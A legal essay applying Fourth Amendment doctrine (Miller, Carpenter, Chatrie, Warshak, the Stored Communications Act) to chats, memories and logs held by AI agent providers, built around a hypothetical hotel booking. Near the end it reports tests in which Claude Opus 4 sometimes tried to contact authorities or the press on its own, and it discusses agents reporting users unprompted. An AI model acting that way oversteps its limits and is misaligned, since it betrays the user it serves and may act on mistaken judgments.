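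Newsom overstates the point about content. As he acknowledges, a file cannot be reconstructed from its hash, so someone holding only the hash cannot tell whether it came from a photograph of a crime or of a holiday. His better argument is that a match links the new file to one that a person has already seen and classified, so the officer has little left to discover. The strength of that argument depends on how exact the matching is. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026), decided three weeks after *Brillhart*, Google's video software could flag a file if any part of it matched, even in slightly modified form. The judges knew of no court that had approved a search based on an inexact match, and they upheld the conviction without deciding whether the officer had needed a warrant.

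Judge Raymond Randolph, concurring, would have ruled for the government outright. He compared Google's algorithms to police sniffer dogs, which are not human either, and thought *Miller* covered files that Johnson had chosen to store with a company that warned him about scanning. He distinguished *Chatrie* because people generate location records merely by using a phone. Raggi had already responded to the dog comparison in *Maher*, where she wrote that a dog's alert may justify a warrant, but the Supreme Court has required police to get one before opening a closed container.

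The U.S. Supreme Court has had an opportunity to resolve the split. In January 2026, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Michael Gasper, whose files Snapchat had scanned. The decision was unanimous, and five of the seven justices relied on the private-search doctrine, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026). Gasper petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court in April. Wisconsin declined to file a response, and the Court then asked for one, according to the docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026).

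These decisions are hard to reconcile with *Smith*, where it made no difference that a machine had replaced the operator. The difference may be that Smith gave the telephone company a number to use, while Maher only stored a file, which Google then examined for its own purposes. Even Newsom relied on an earlier viewing by a person, and he expressly left open whether a private search needs any human involvement. A court would face that question if an AI model flagged an image nobody had seen before.

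### A locker that reads the letters

An AI agent's provider sometimes simply stores data. If Ana uploads a copy of her passport for future bookings, the provider resembles Google Drive, and the reasoning in *Lowers* fits well. Ana should also keep her protection against police searches of her mailbox when she lets an AI agent into it. If Google's ability to scan her mail doesn't end that protection, letting an agent look for travel dates shouldn't either.

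Her booking request is a harder case because, like Miller's cheque, it is meant for the company that receives it. Boggs's distinction between an intermediary and an intended recipient therefore does not help her. The hotel comparison is also weaker, since an AI agent has to read the request to do its job, whereas a maid does not need to read a guest's post.

An AI agent also produces information that no person stored. Suppose it reads the medical letter and saves a note that Ana has a heart condition and needs a room near the lift. Unlike a hash, which reveals nothing about a picture, this note would reveal the letter's contents to the police without their opening it. Prosecutors could call the note the provider's own business record, like the bank's microfilm in *Miller*. Ana could reply that a software-made summary of a private letter deserves the same protection as the letter. Her argument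 is better, because otherwise the police could avoid the warrant rule by asking for the summary, but neither *Warshak* nor the scanning cases decide the question.

The hotel also has a copy of Ana's medical letter, which the software emailed to it. As the Second Circuit noted in *Maher*, the Ninth Circuit has suggested that a sender's expectation of privacy in an email lasts only until delivery. If so, the police could ask the hotel for the letter, whatever protection Ana has against her provider. The storage cases do not resolve whether Ana gave up her privacy when the software sent the letter, because a storage locker does not send its contents to anyone. If a court attributes the email to Ana, she disclosed the letter herself; otherwise, she can argue that she never voluntarily conveyed it to anyone at the hotel.

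## Location records in Carpenter and Chatrie

Whether Ana "voluntarily conveyed" her letter to anyone depends on what counts as sharing. The Supreme Court gave its fullest recent answers in two cases where police obtained company records of where robbers' phones had been. In both, the Court refused to apply *Miller* and *Smith*.

### Carpenter's phone

In 2011 police arrested four men suspected of robbing Radio Shack and T-Mobile stores in Detroit. One of them confessed that the group had robbed nine stores in Michigan and Ohio, and he gave the FBI some of his accomplices' phone numbers. Prosecutors then obtained court orders for the phone records of Timothy Carpenter and several other suspects under a provision of the Stored Communications Act that does not require probable cause.

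The records in *Carpenter* were cell-site location information. A phone connects to nearby antennas, usually the closest, and the carrier logs which antenna it used and when. Carpenter's carriers handed over 12,898 location points, an average of 101 a day. The points placed his phone near four of the robberies, and he received a sentence of more than 100 years.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held by five to four that the government had conducted a search and would generally need a warrant for such records. Chief Justice Roberts's opinion explains that two lines of precedent bore on the case. In *Jones*, the GPS case, five justices had thought that long-term tracking invades privacy even on public roads. But Carpenter had also shared his location with his carriers, much as Smith had told the telephone company whom he was calling.

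Roberts thought the records were far more revealing than dialled numbers or cheques, because a phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices. Carriers kept every customer's records for up to five years, so the police could retrace the movements of someone they had not suspected at the time. Roberts contrasted the carriers with a nosy neighbour, who sometimes looks away and forgets things.

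He also thought that Carpenter had not truly "shared" his location. Carrying a phone is "indispensable to participation in modern society", and the phone creates the record without the owner doing anything "beyond powering up". Justice Marshall had made a similar argument about the telephone in his *Smith* dissent, and a majority now accepted it, though only for one kind of record.

Roberts called the decision narrow. It did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*, and it took no position on real-time tracking or on "other business records that might incidentally reveal location information". Police could still use subpoenas in most investigations and act without a warrant in an emergency such as a child abduction.

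Justice Anthony Kennedy objected in dissent that the government now needed a warrant to learn whether a person had been within several hundred city blocks of a robbery, but still needed none to collect records of every credit card purchase he made over months or years. Kennedy was right that card records can be as intimate as location records, but that is at least as good a reason to doubt *Miller* as to doubt *Carpenter*.

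### Seven days, two days or 127

In Carpenter, the Court held that obtaining seven days of cell-site records is a search. In a footnote, Roberts declined to say whether the police could obtain records for a shorter period without triggering the Fourth Amendment.

The seven-day figure comes from the prosecutors' request to Sprint. They had asked another carrier, MetroPCS, for 152 days of records and received 127. They asked Sprint for seven days, covering a robbery in Ohio, and received only two. The government suggested a seven-day cut-off as a fallback and treated the Sprint request as the relevant period. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, asked how the government could have searched five days of records "it was never even sent".

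The larger batch of records in *Carpenter* covered 127 days, but the holding concerned seven. Eight years later, in *Chatrie*, Justice Samuel Alito repeatedly compared *Carpenter*'s 127 days with the two hours in the new case. Justice Elena Kagan complained that the larger figure made his comparison "sound stronger". Alito replied that he did not dispute where *Carpenter* had drawn the line.

### A geofence in Midlothian

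On 20 May 2019 a man with a gun robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and left on foot with $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage showed that he had come from the corner of a neighbouring church, apparently talking on a phone. The police had no suspect, so in June they asked a magistrate for a geofence warrant, which orders a company to disclose which phones were within a set area at a given time. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

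The data came from Location History, a Google service that recorded where a user's phone was about every two minutes. The warrant drew a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the credit union and set out three steps:

| Step | What Google had to produce | Users |
|---|---|---|
| One | Locations inside the circle from 4.20 to 5.20 p.m., without names | 19 |
| Two | Locations inside and outside the circle from 3.50 to 5.50 p.m., without names | 9 |
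| Three | Names and contact details | 3 |

The warrant gave little detail on how the police should choose which users went on to the next step, beyond that they would "attempt to narrow down the list" by comparing the data with what they knew about the crime. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out in a concurrence that officers first asked for more data on all 19 users and cut the list only because Google insisted. Even the nine users left on the list included people whose records showed trips to homes, a school and a hospital.

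Okello Chatrie was one of the three users Google named. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it. The trial judge thought the warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. Chatrie pleaded guilty and appealed. A panel of the Fourth Circuit held that there had been no search. The full court then split seven to seven on that question and affirmed in one sentence.

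The Supreme Court vacated that judgment on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three. Kagan wrote for herself and four others. Roberts joined her opinion in full, although at the argument in April he had asked why people should expect privacy in data they voluntarily share with companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *John Roberts questions ‘expectation of privacy’ for voluntarily shared location data* (2026). Gorsuch supplied the sixth vote but rejected Kagan's reasoning.

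Kagan wrote that everything the Court had relied on in *Carpenter* applied "as well or better" to Location History. Cell-site records had placed Carpenter's phone in a sector of between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles. Location History could place a phone within about 20 metres, a circle with less than 1/250 of the area of the smallest sector. It also typically took 720 readings a day, compared with 101 in Carpenter's records, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on.

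### Two hours out of a complete record

The government argued mainly that two hours of movements reveal little about anyone. Kagan answered that a single trip to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer can reveal a great deal. Police could also draw a geofence around a political rally and see who came.

More basically, she argued that the Fourth Amendment has never depended on how much the police find. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), a case about a thermal imager aimed at a house, the Court said that an officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only the hall rug has still searched the house. The FBI also searched Katz, though its recordings of him lasted only 18 minutes. With Location History, the police choose which two hours they want from a complete log, so a short request does not mean they had little to choose from.

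The government relied on *United States v. Knotts* (1983), in which police had used a beeper to help them follow a car. Kagan replied that the Court had limited that decision to rudimentary technology and public roads, whereas a phone also goes indoors. The government's lawyer conceded that tracking someone into a home, even for two hours, would "probably" be a search, but said that Chatrie had not gone home. The concession damaged the government's case because an officer needs to know whether to get a warrant before he looks at the data, and he cannot know what it will show until he has looked. Kerr had defended the third-party doctrine partly because it gave the police a clear rule in advance, but in *Chatrie* the need for such a rule favoured the phone's owner.

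### Why opting in did not count

The government had a better argument about choice. Carpenter's phone generated cell-site records whenever it was in use, but Location History was off until a user turned it on. Only about a third of Google account holders had done so, which suggested that people could manage without it.

Kagan first replied by describing how Google got people to agree. It prompted them when they opened an account, when they set up an Android phone, and when they set up various apps. It warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" unless they agreed. Google did not tell people in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record their location, or that the government might obtain the results. Kagan also doubted the one-third figure, which seemed to include millions of account holders in countries where collecting the data is illegal.

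Those facts would not help someone using a service with a candid prompt. But Kagan also objected to any test based on how many people use a feature. The government's lawyer had said at the argument that the case would be "much closer" if 80% of active account holders had turned Location History on. Kagan asked whether users would lose their protection if the feature became less popular, and how a police officer could be expected to know.

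Her broadest reply was that nearly everything on a smartphone requires some kind of opt-in, including sending an email through Gmail or uploading a photograph. If an opt-in ended Fourth Amendment protection, email would lose it too. She concluded that people do not share private information with companies "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

The opinion is weak where Kagan describes true sharing as "wanting a third party to see or use" the information. That description would explain why Smith lost, since he wanted the telephone company to use the number he dialled. But Google also had to use Location History users' locations to give them commute updates and recommendations based on their usual movements. Perhaps Kagan meant that people wanted these features and merely put up with Google having the data. If so, Smith and Chatrie differ less than the opinion suggests, because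 Smith wanted a connected call and had no particular wish to inform the telephone company.

Kagan also thought Location History deserved protection because the records were "more the individual's own" than cell-site data. Most people do not know that cell-site records exist and would never ask to see them. Google's users looked up their Location History to find a restaurant they had liked or to check when they had visited a friend, and they could edit it. Kagan compared it to a personal journal and grouped it with emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which people reasonably regard as theirs even when Google stores them.

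Google used the same records to improve its apps, so they were partly business records, as Miller's were. Kagan still considered them the user's. People don't have to use a record as a journal to have some protection, because the Court had already protected cell-site data, which most customers never look at. But using a record that way strengthens their claim to protection, which may matter most when the record is less revealing than a map of someone's movements.

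### What the Court decided and what it sent back

The Court held that the police conduct a search when they obtain a phone's Location History from the company that stores it, however short the period. Kagan also wrote, more generally, that a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy in "records about his cell phone's location". NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), from the University of North Carolina's School of Government, predicts that the rule will apply to other apps and gives the example of Starbucks, which states in its privacy notice that it collects customers' precise location. If Ana's AI agent came with a phone app that logged where she was, the police would presumably need a warrant for that log. A hotel booking also suggests where she will be on a certain night, but it is not a record of her phone's location, and the Court in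 *Carpenter* did not decide how to treat business records of that kind.

Kagan's comments on emails, photographs and calendars are reasoning rather than a ruling, because nobody had asked the Court to rule on them. Lower courts will still take them seriously. Her sentence about the ordinary things people do on their phones could apply broadly, possibly even to conversations with AI. Alito asked whether police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments. He thought the third-party doctrine still covered all of them, and the majority did not say. According to NC Criminal Law, the decision "casts serious doubt" on the doctrine for digital information. Gorsuch asked whether the majority meant to give it "a quiet burial". But trial judges still have to follow *Miller* in cases about bank records.

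The Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the search was reasonable. At each of the three steps, the warrant must have rested on probable cause and described the search specifically enough. Chatrie compares step one to a general warrant, the kind of open-ended authority to search that the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent, and says steps two and three left too much to the police. Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have held at least the last two steps unconstitutional. A former magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged the Fourth Circuit to find the warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*. By 20 October the court had scheduled argument, as Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026) reported.

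Chatrie's conviction will probably stand whatever the Fourth Circuit decides about the warrant. NC Criminal Law expects the courts to find that the officers relied on the warrant in good faith, an issue the justices declined to take up. Alito, joined on this point by Justice Clarence Thomas, called the decision an advisory opinion for that reason. He added that the procedure was obsolete, since Google has moved Location History onto users' devices and says it can no longer answer such warrants.

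### Keys with a valet

Gorsuch thinks judges cannot know which expectations of privacy are reasonable and should stop guessing. He would instead ask whether the government searched a person's "papers" or "effects", the words in the Fourth Amendment. He takes "effects" to mean nearly any personal property.

Gorsuch had set out the idea in his *Carpenter* dissent. Someone who gives a car key to a valet or leaves a dog with a neighbour creates a bailment, in which the owner hands over a thing for a particular purpose and continues to own it. A keeper who uses it for something else is liable to the owner. Gorsuch argued that people may leave data with a company on the same terms. He thought Carpenter might have had a good claim of this kind, because a federal statute gives customers some control over their location data, but Carpenter had barely raised the argument.

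Chatrie did raise the property argument. Gorsuch pointed out that Google's own agreement called Location History "your" information. Users could review, edit, export and delete it, and Google promised to guard it against unauthorised disclosure. The laws of Virginia, Texas and Georgia treat computer data as property. In 2023 the Colorado Supreme Court found that police interfered with a man's possessory interest in his search history by copying it. Gorsuch also cited *Skinner*, the railway drug-testing case, to argue that Google had acted as the government's instrument because the government had compelled it to go through Chatrie's data.

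This approach is attractive because reading a contract or a statute is easier for a judge than measuring society's expectations. But a company can rewrite its contract. If Google had called the records "our information" and removed the delete button, Chatrie's claim would have been much weaker. Gorsuch partly addressed this problem in *Carpenter* by noting that under *Ex parte Jackson* no act of Congress could authorise postal workers to open sealed letters. There may therefore be a minimum of protection that ordinary law cannot take away, though he did not say whether terms of service could.

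Alito objected instead that the police never received Chatrie's files. Google used them to generate a spreadsheet of where certain phones had been, and nobody owns the fact that he was at a credit union at 4.50 p.m. If Chatrie had written a memoir about his crimes, Alito argued, the police could have asked the proofreader whether he was there. This is a good objection to a theory based purely on property, because the police could get round the protection by asking for a summary of a file instead of the file itself. An approach based on privacy is less vulnerable, since the summary can reveal just as much.

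Kagan wrote that property law helps shape what people expect to be private, so the two approaches will sometimes agree. She did not think she had to choose between them. Gorsuch saw "hints" of his own view in her remark that users regard the records as theirs.

### Alito's travel agency and Barrett's paragraph

Alito imagined that Chatrie spent his free time on road trips and signed a contract with a travel agency. The agency would suggest places to visit and things to do, and in return it could keep a detailed chronicle of his travels and use it to develop its business and advertise. If a grand jury had subpoenaed the chronicle, Alito wrote, Chatrie could not have objected, because until the late nineteenth century the law did not treat an order to produce documents as a search.

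The comparison is a fair description of Google's business. But the imaginary client loses because of the old rule about document orders, and he would also lose under it if he had left his diary with a bank for safekeeping. Roberts had already rejected that rule in *Carpenter*, where he warned that it would let the government subpoena private letters. No other justice joined this part of Alito's dissent.

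Alito's argument from more recent law does depend on the kind of business Google is. In *Miller*, the bank was a party to the customer's dealings and had its own reasons for keeping records. Google was likewise "no neutral custodian", because it used people's locations to send them targeted advertising. It also told users that it might share the information with the police. Alito added that location records covering two hours around a credit union reveal much less than Carpenter's records did, and that Chatrie had chosen to turn the service on.

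Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined that argument and wrote a one-paragraph dissent. She had "no quarrel" with *Carpenter* or with the Court's decision to hear the case. In her view, Chatrie could not reasonably expect data about his "public movements" to stay private once he had chosen to give it to Google. Her vote shows that a judge can accept *Carpenter* and still think an opt-in matters. Thomas joined only the part of Alito's dissent in which Alito argued that the Court should not have heard the case, so Alito and Barrett were the only justices to say in *Chatrie* that the police had not conducted a search.

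### Software that really is a travel agent

Ana's AI agent does what the agency in Alito's comparison does, and also makes the bookings. Her request fits that comparison better than Location History did. Google recorded Chatrie's movements all day, whether or not he was using his phone. Ana told the provider's service what she wanted so that it would act on the information, which comes close to Kagan's description of true sharing. A human travel agency would keep a note of the dates, the price limit and the hotel it chose, and the police could probably subpoena that note under *Miller*.

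But a travel agency normally knows only what its clients tell it. Ana gave her AI agent access to her whole mailbox, which is more like handing car keys to a valet. The valet may park the car but may not read the papers in the glove compartment, and they still belong to the driver if he does. On Gorsuch's view, Ana's medical letter would likewise remain hers, and if the agent sent it to the hotel, that would be like the valet lending the car to a friend.

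The valet comparison works less well for what the AI agent writes down. A valet returns the car and keeps nothing, whereas the AI agent creates notes and action logs that Ana never handed over. Gorsuch faced the same difficulty with Location History, which Google generated, and he relied on the rights that the contract gave Chatrie. If the provider lets Ana read, correct and delete what the AI agent remembers about her, those memories look like the journal in *Chatrie*, and she would have a good argument under Kagan's or Gorsuch's approach. An action log that the provider keeps for its own engineers is closer to Carpenter's cell-site records. To protect it, she would have to show that it was very revealing and that she could not realistically have avoided creating it, which is hard to show for the log of a hotel booking she could have made herself.

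The provider could therefore be a travel agency for one record and a valet for another from the same task. For some records, it would be both. A screenshot might show the hotel's payment page next to Ana's open letter, and the police could ask for it as evidence of the booking.

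## Government access to AI chats and agent records

Investigators already ask AI companies for users' conversations, and in the known federal cases they got a warrant first. This is good for users, but it has given judges little reason to decide whether the Constitution requires a warrant.

### Warrants so far

In September 2025 federal agents obtained a warrant for OpenAI's records on an unidentified ChatGPT user. They suspected him of running websites that hosted child sexual abuse material. He had told an undercover agent about two of his prompts, both unrelated to the suspected crime, and had shared ChatGPT's answers. One prompt, according to the Congressional Research Service, asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*. The agents used that prompt and ChatGPT's responses to specify the account, and demanded the user's name, internet addresses and session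 history for April 2025.

OpenAI apparently responded to the ChatGPT warrant with a spreadsheet. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considers the warrant properly limited, because hardly anyone else could have typed the same prompt and received the same long answers. But if OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can presumably find every account that used a common one. Pfefferkorn calls a demand for every account that used a given prompt a "reverse prompt warrant". A search for everyone who looked up a certain street address, for example, might identify an arsonist along with party guests and a pizza delivery driver. The Fifth Circuit held in 2024 that geofence warrants, which work in a similar way, are unconstitutional general warrants, and the Supreme Court did not settle that question in *Chatrie*.

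In *United States v. Kim*, prosecutors had charged Richard Kim, the former chief executive of Zero Edge, with defrauding investors, and they obtained a warrant for his ChatGPT records. On 15 June 2026 his lawyers asked the court to quash the warrant, arguing that it was too broad and would expose his communications with them, according to Lee (2026), in *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege*. Judge Lorna Schofield told OpenAI to wait while she considered the motion. She then refused to quash the warrant but left Kim free to claim privilege over particular items later, as Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) report in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*. Because the government had a warrant, she did not need to decide whether it could have obtained the records without one.

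In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no federal ruling on whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their AI chats. Suarez and Mieczkowski still called the law unsettled in July, two weeks after *Chatrie*, and no federal court appears to have decided the question since.

A test case is most likely to come from a company that accepts less than a warrant. OpenAI's policy is to disclose user content to law enforcement only for "a valid warrant or equivalent", whereas xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant". Pfefferkorn (2026) notes in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the FBI nevertheless used a warrant to get a suspect's Grok prompts. Police can also get chats without going to the company. In one vandalism case, they found incriminating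 ChatGPT conversations on a suspect's phone after he gave them his passcode and agreed to a search.

### If the software is a tool

If the law treats an AI agent as a tool, typing to it is much like writing in a diary or editing a document. The digital-rights group EFF makes this comparison and concludes that police need a warrant. The comparison also fits Justice Kagan's description of Location History in *Chatrie* as a kind of personal journal, since a chat log is closer to an actual journal than a list of map coordinates.

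Suarez and Mieczkowski warn lawyers not to rely on *Chatrie* alone, since it concerned location data. They would start with *Warshak* and use *Chatrie* to answer the argument that the user gave up her privacy by sharing. That order is right because calling the software a tool means only that the software is not a recipient of the information. The company that runs it still has a copy, and *Warshak* explains why a company can hold someone's words without ending her privacy in them.

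Before *Chatrie*, Perkins Coie summarised the views of a panel of privacy lawyers, who also drew on *Carpenter*. They argued that chat histories let the police look back over months of a person's thoughts at little cost, and that people increasingly depend on the software that creates them. But they thought a court might find no reasonable expectation of privacy where a user relies on several layers of AI agents and outside plug-ins, because so many companies could see the data. That would be a poor reason to deny protection, given *Warshak*'s comparison with the post office. The practical danger is that each company may keep its own copy under its own terms, and the police need only one copy.

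### If the provider is someone the user told

*Miller* applies most naturally if the user's prompt is a message to the provider. AI companies have sometimes encouraged that reading. In August 2026 OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit because the plaintiff had accepted terms saying that prompts "may be disclosed to third parties", according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). Google warns users of its chatbot not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see, according to Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era*.

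At least one federal judge has reasoned in a similar way, though not in a Fourth Amendment case. The New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement asked for a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI offered to search the sample and produce only the conversations involving the plaintiffs' works, according to the National Law Review, but a magistrate judge ordered it to produce the whole sample. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. According to an opinion piece in Common Dreams, he thought users had a weaker privacy interest in the chats than in wiretapped calls because they had voluntarily disclosed the chats to a company that kept them in the ordinary course of business.

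Stein was applying the rules on exchanging evidence in a civil suit, and he ruled before the Supreme Court refused, in *Chatrie*, to treat ordinary use of a phone service as voluntary disclosure. That decision makes his reasoning much weaker when the police want a named person's chats. Even so, a court could protect long conversations about someone's health or marriage but leave a bare instruction to buy something without protection, as with Miller's cheques.

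The same lawsuit also weakens the comparison with a private journal, because users could not always erase their chats by deleting them. Suarez and Mieczkowski note that OpenAI had to preserve even chats that users had deleted or marked as temporary. The court later scaled the order back, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved for the case.

### If the software is like a legal agent

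US law has generally not treated what people tell their own agents as more private than what they tell a bank. Conversations with lawyers, therapists, clergy and spouses can be privileged, but the privilege comes from that particular relationship. A broker or an assistant can usually be made to testify about what the principal told them.

The Supreme Court applied this view to documents in *Couch v. United States* (1973). Lillian Couch, a restaurant owner, had for years given her business records to an independent accountant who prepared her tax returns. The tax authorities issued him a summons for the records. The Court rejected Couch's constitutional objections, even though the accountant worked for her and owed her loyalty. It reasoned partly that she knew much of the information would have to go into her returns, and it noted that federal law recognises no accountant's privilege.

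In *Stoner v. California* (1964), a hotel clerk let police into a guest's room without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that only the guest could give up his rights, personally or through an agent, and that "strained applications of the law of agency" could not erode them. A user could therefore argue that her AI agent cannot consent to a police search of her account unless she authorised it to. Treating the AI as her legal agent might stop it from waiving her rights without her permission, but it would not make what she told it confidential.

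### Kurtz and the search-engine comparison

The Pennsylvania Supreme Court's *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) is the main recent authority against protecting prompts. State police investigating a 2016 rape got a warrant requiring Google to identify anyone who had searched for the victim's name or address in the week before the attack. Someone had searched for the address twice a few hours before the attack, on an internet connection that the police traced to John Kurtz.

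Justice David Wecht, writing for a plurality, concluded that Kurtz had no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches. He distinguished *Carpenter* because a phone leaves location records whether or not its owner wants it to, whereas people choose to type a search, and Google tells them it collects what they type. A prompt is just as deliberate as a search, so his reasoning would apply to Ana's request. *Kurtz* also shows that a warrant does not always keep judges from deciding the constitutional question, since the police had one.

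*Kurtz* was decided six months before *Chatrie*, in which the government made a similar argument about choice and lost. But *Kurtz* was about online searches, and Justice Alito's question about whether *Chatrie* protects them went unanswered. Unlike the *Kurtz* court, Colorado's highest court found a privacy interest in search history in *People v. Seymour* (2023), under its state constitution. It said that judges must examine warrants for such records with "scrupulous exactitude" because searches involve free expression. *Seymour* is the better guide to prompts, because a prompt may contain a paragraph of someone's reasoning, while a search is usually a few words, and Justice Kagan's answer to the opt-in argument also applies to typing a prompt.

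### Sorting the records

An AI agent's provider holds conversations and other records, which can be as ordinary as a receipt or as private as a diary. A single rule for all of them would be either too strict for the ordinary records or too weak for the private ones.

| Agent record | Closest precedent | What the police probably need |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The emails in *Warshak*; for a bare order to pay or book, the cheques in *Miller* | A warrant, with more doubt about bare orders |
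| Memories that the user can read and edit | The journal-like records in *Chatrie* | A warrant |
| Purchases made | The bank records in *Miller* | A subpoena |
| Messages to counterparties | The emails in *Warshak* | A warrant for the provider's copy |
| System logs | The dialled numbers in *Smith*; *Carpenter* if they track a phone's location | A subpoena or court order, unless they contain content or a phone's location |

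System logs are the hardest records to classify. One line might record only that the software contacted a hotel's website at 3.14 p.m., while the next might record that it opened a letter from a cardiologist and noted the diagnosis. The Stored Communications Act defines contents as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, and the second line meets that definition even if a system created it automatically. Courts should use the same test under the Fourth Amendment, so that a user's rights do not depend on the file format a provider chooses.

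Prosecutors would reply that the log belongs to the provider because the provider wrote it. Before the *Chatrie* ruling, Kerr (2026) argued in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* that even Location History records were probably not the user's own "papers". *Hey You, Get Out of My Cloud Data!*, a note in the *California Law Review*, builds on *Seymour* to argue that users have a possessory interest in their data, based on a right to exclude others. Such a right is harder to picture for a log that the user has never seen and cannot open than for an uploaded passport.

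For purchases, it would make little difference if courts protected the provider's copy. Ana's card company and the hotel each have a record of the $900, and under *Miller* the Fourth Amendment still doesn't protect the card company's record.

### The hotel's copy

Ana's hotel received a booking and a medical letter. Classifying the software as a tool, a third party or an agent would not give her control over those copies, because the hotel is an outsider under all three. The Fourth Amendment does not stop a hotel manager from voluntarily giving them to a detective who asks for them.

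If the manager refuses, the hotel can assert its own rights. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), hotel owners challenged a city law that required them to show guest registers to the police on demand. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it gave the owners no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment for refusing. The ruling protected the owners' interest in the registers as their business records, so a guest who wanted to keep her name from the police would have had to rely on the hotel to object.

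### Whether the 1986 Act covers AI providers

If the Stored Communications Act covers an AI provider, the provider may not disclose the contents of users' communications unless an exception applies. If it doesn't, the provider is much freer to give them to the government voluntarily, because the Fourth Amendment does not bind private companies.

Pfefferkorn argues that the Act covers AI companies. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the data passing between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though only a computer is at the other end. In some cases, they have also treated search queries as the contents of communications. She adds that the agent who applied for the 2025 OpenAI warrant cited the Act, though she admits he may just have copied his usual template. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* also lists OpenAI among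 the companies the law governs, along with Google and Verizon.

On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited the Act to keep an 18-year-old's conversations with ChatGPT under seal. She had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February, and survivors, families and the province sued OpenAI over the conversations. Corley ordered the release of most of the chats on 8 December. Her finding was about what OpenAI had shown in a dispute over sealing, so another judge could still decide that the Act applies.

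The Act's wording gives sceptics some support. It protects contents held by a remote computing service only if the company keeps them solely to provide storage or processing and has no authority to look at them for other purposes. A provider that trains its models on users' chats may fail that test. The Act also lets the intended recipient of a message consent to its disclosure. If the provider is the intended recipient of a prompt, it could consent to disclosing the prompt itself, which would leave very little protection. An email that an AI agent sends to a hotel fits the Act much better, because the hotel is plainly the recipient. The Act may therefore protect one part of a task and not another.

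Even when the Act applies, it does not require courts to exclude evidence that the police obtained in breach of it, as Perkins Coie notes, so a defendant usually needs a constitutional argument too. Pervaiz (2026) points out that the Act's definitions also shape Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect foreigners' communications from US providers without individual warrants. An AI company that wins the Act's protection for its users may therefore also become easier for intelligence agencies to reach.

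*Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) proposes replacing the Act's patchwork of rules with a single warrant requirement for content. That would be simpler, provided Congress also made clear that AI companies must follow it.

### When the provider or the software tells the police

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025, eight months before the attack, but did not alert the police. She opened another account. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry". According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI is asking a Florida court to dismiss a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it had no duty to warn anyone.

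A provider can usually choose to report a user to the government. Where the Stored Communications Act applies, it allows disclosure if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. The Fourth Amendment does not restrict the report unless the provider was acting as the government's instrument. The police may read what the provider's staff read and passed on, but a tip about one conversation does not entitle them to the rest of the account.

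If the lawsuits lead courts to hold that AI companies must warn the police about dangerous users, the companies will have a reason to monitor far more conversations. Defendants could then argue that the law had forced the companies to search on the government's behalf.

An AI agent might also send a report without anyone at the provider deciding that it should. In tests of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic published in 2025, the model sometimes tried to contact the authorities or the press when testers gave it evidence of serious wrongdoing, access to email and an instruction to act boldly.

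If Ana's AI agent reported her to the police, the message would not be a government search under any of the three labels, because the police had not asked for it. If the software is like a legal agent, it resembles Hoffa's confidant, Partin, except that Partin was already working for the police. The Restatement (Second) of Agency, an older summary of the case law, even let an agent reveal that the principal was committing a crime. If the software is a tool, the report must count as somebody's act. The provider, which built and ran the system, is a more plausible source than Ana, since it would be strange to say that she had informed on herself. She might sue the provider for breaking a promise of confidentiality, but that would not keep the evidence out of court. Her better protection is the judge who decides whether a machine's tip amounts to probable cause, since software can mistake a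 draft crime novel for a plan.

### The request for Ana's records

If a detective subpoenaed Ana's provider for all her agent records, the provider could probably hand over her name, payment details and the record of the $900 purchase. It should refuse to produce her prompts, memories and medical letter without a warrant, as a provider with a policy like OpenAI's would. If it gave them up, Ana would have a strong argument for excluding the letter under *Warshak* and a good one for excluding the memories under *Chatrie*. Her booking instruction would be harder to protect.

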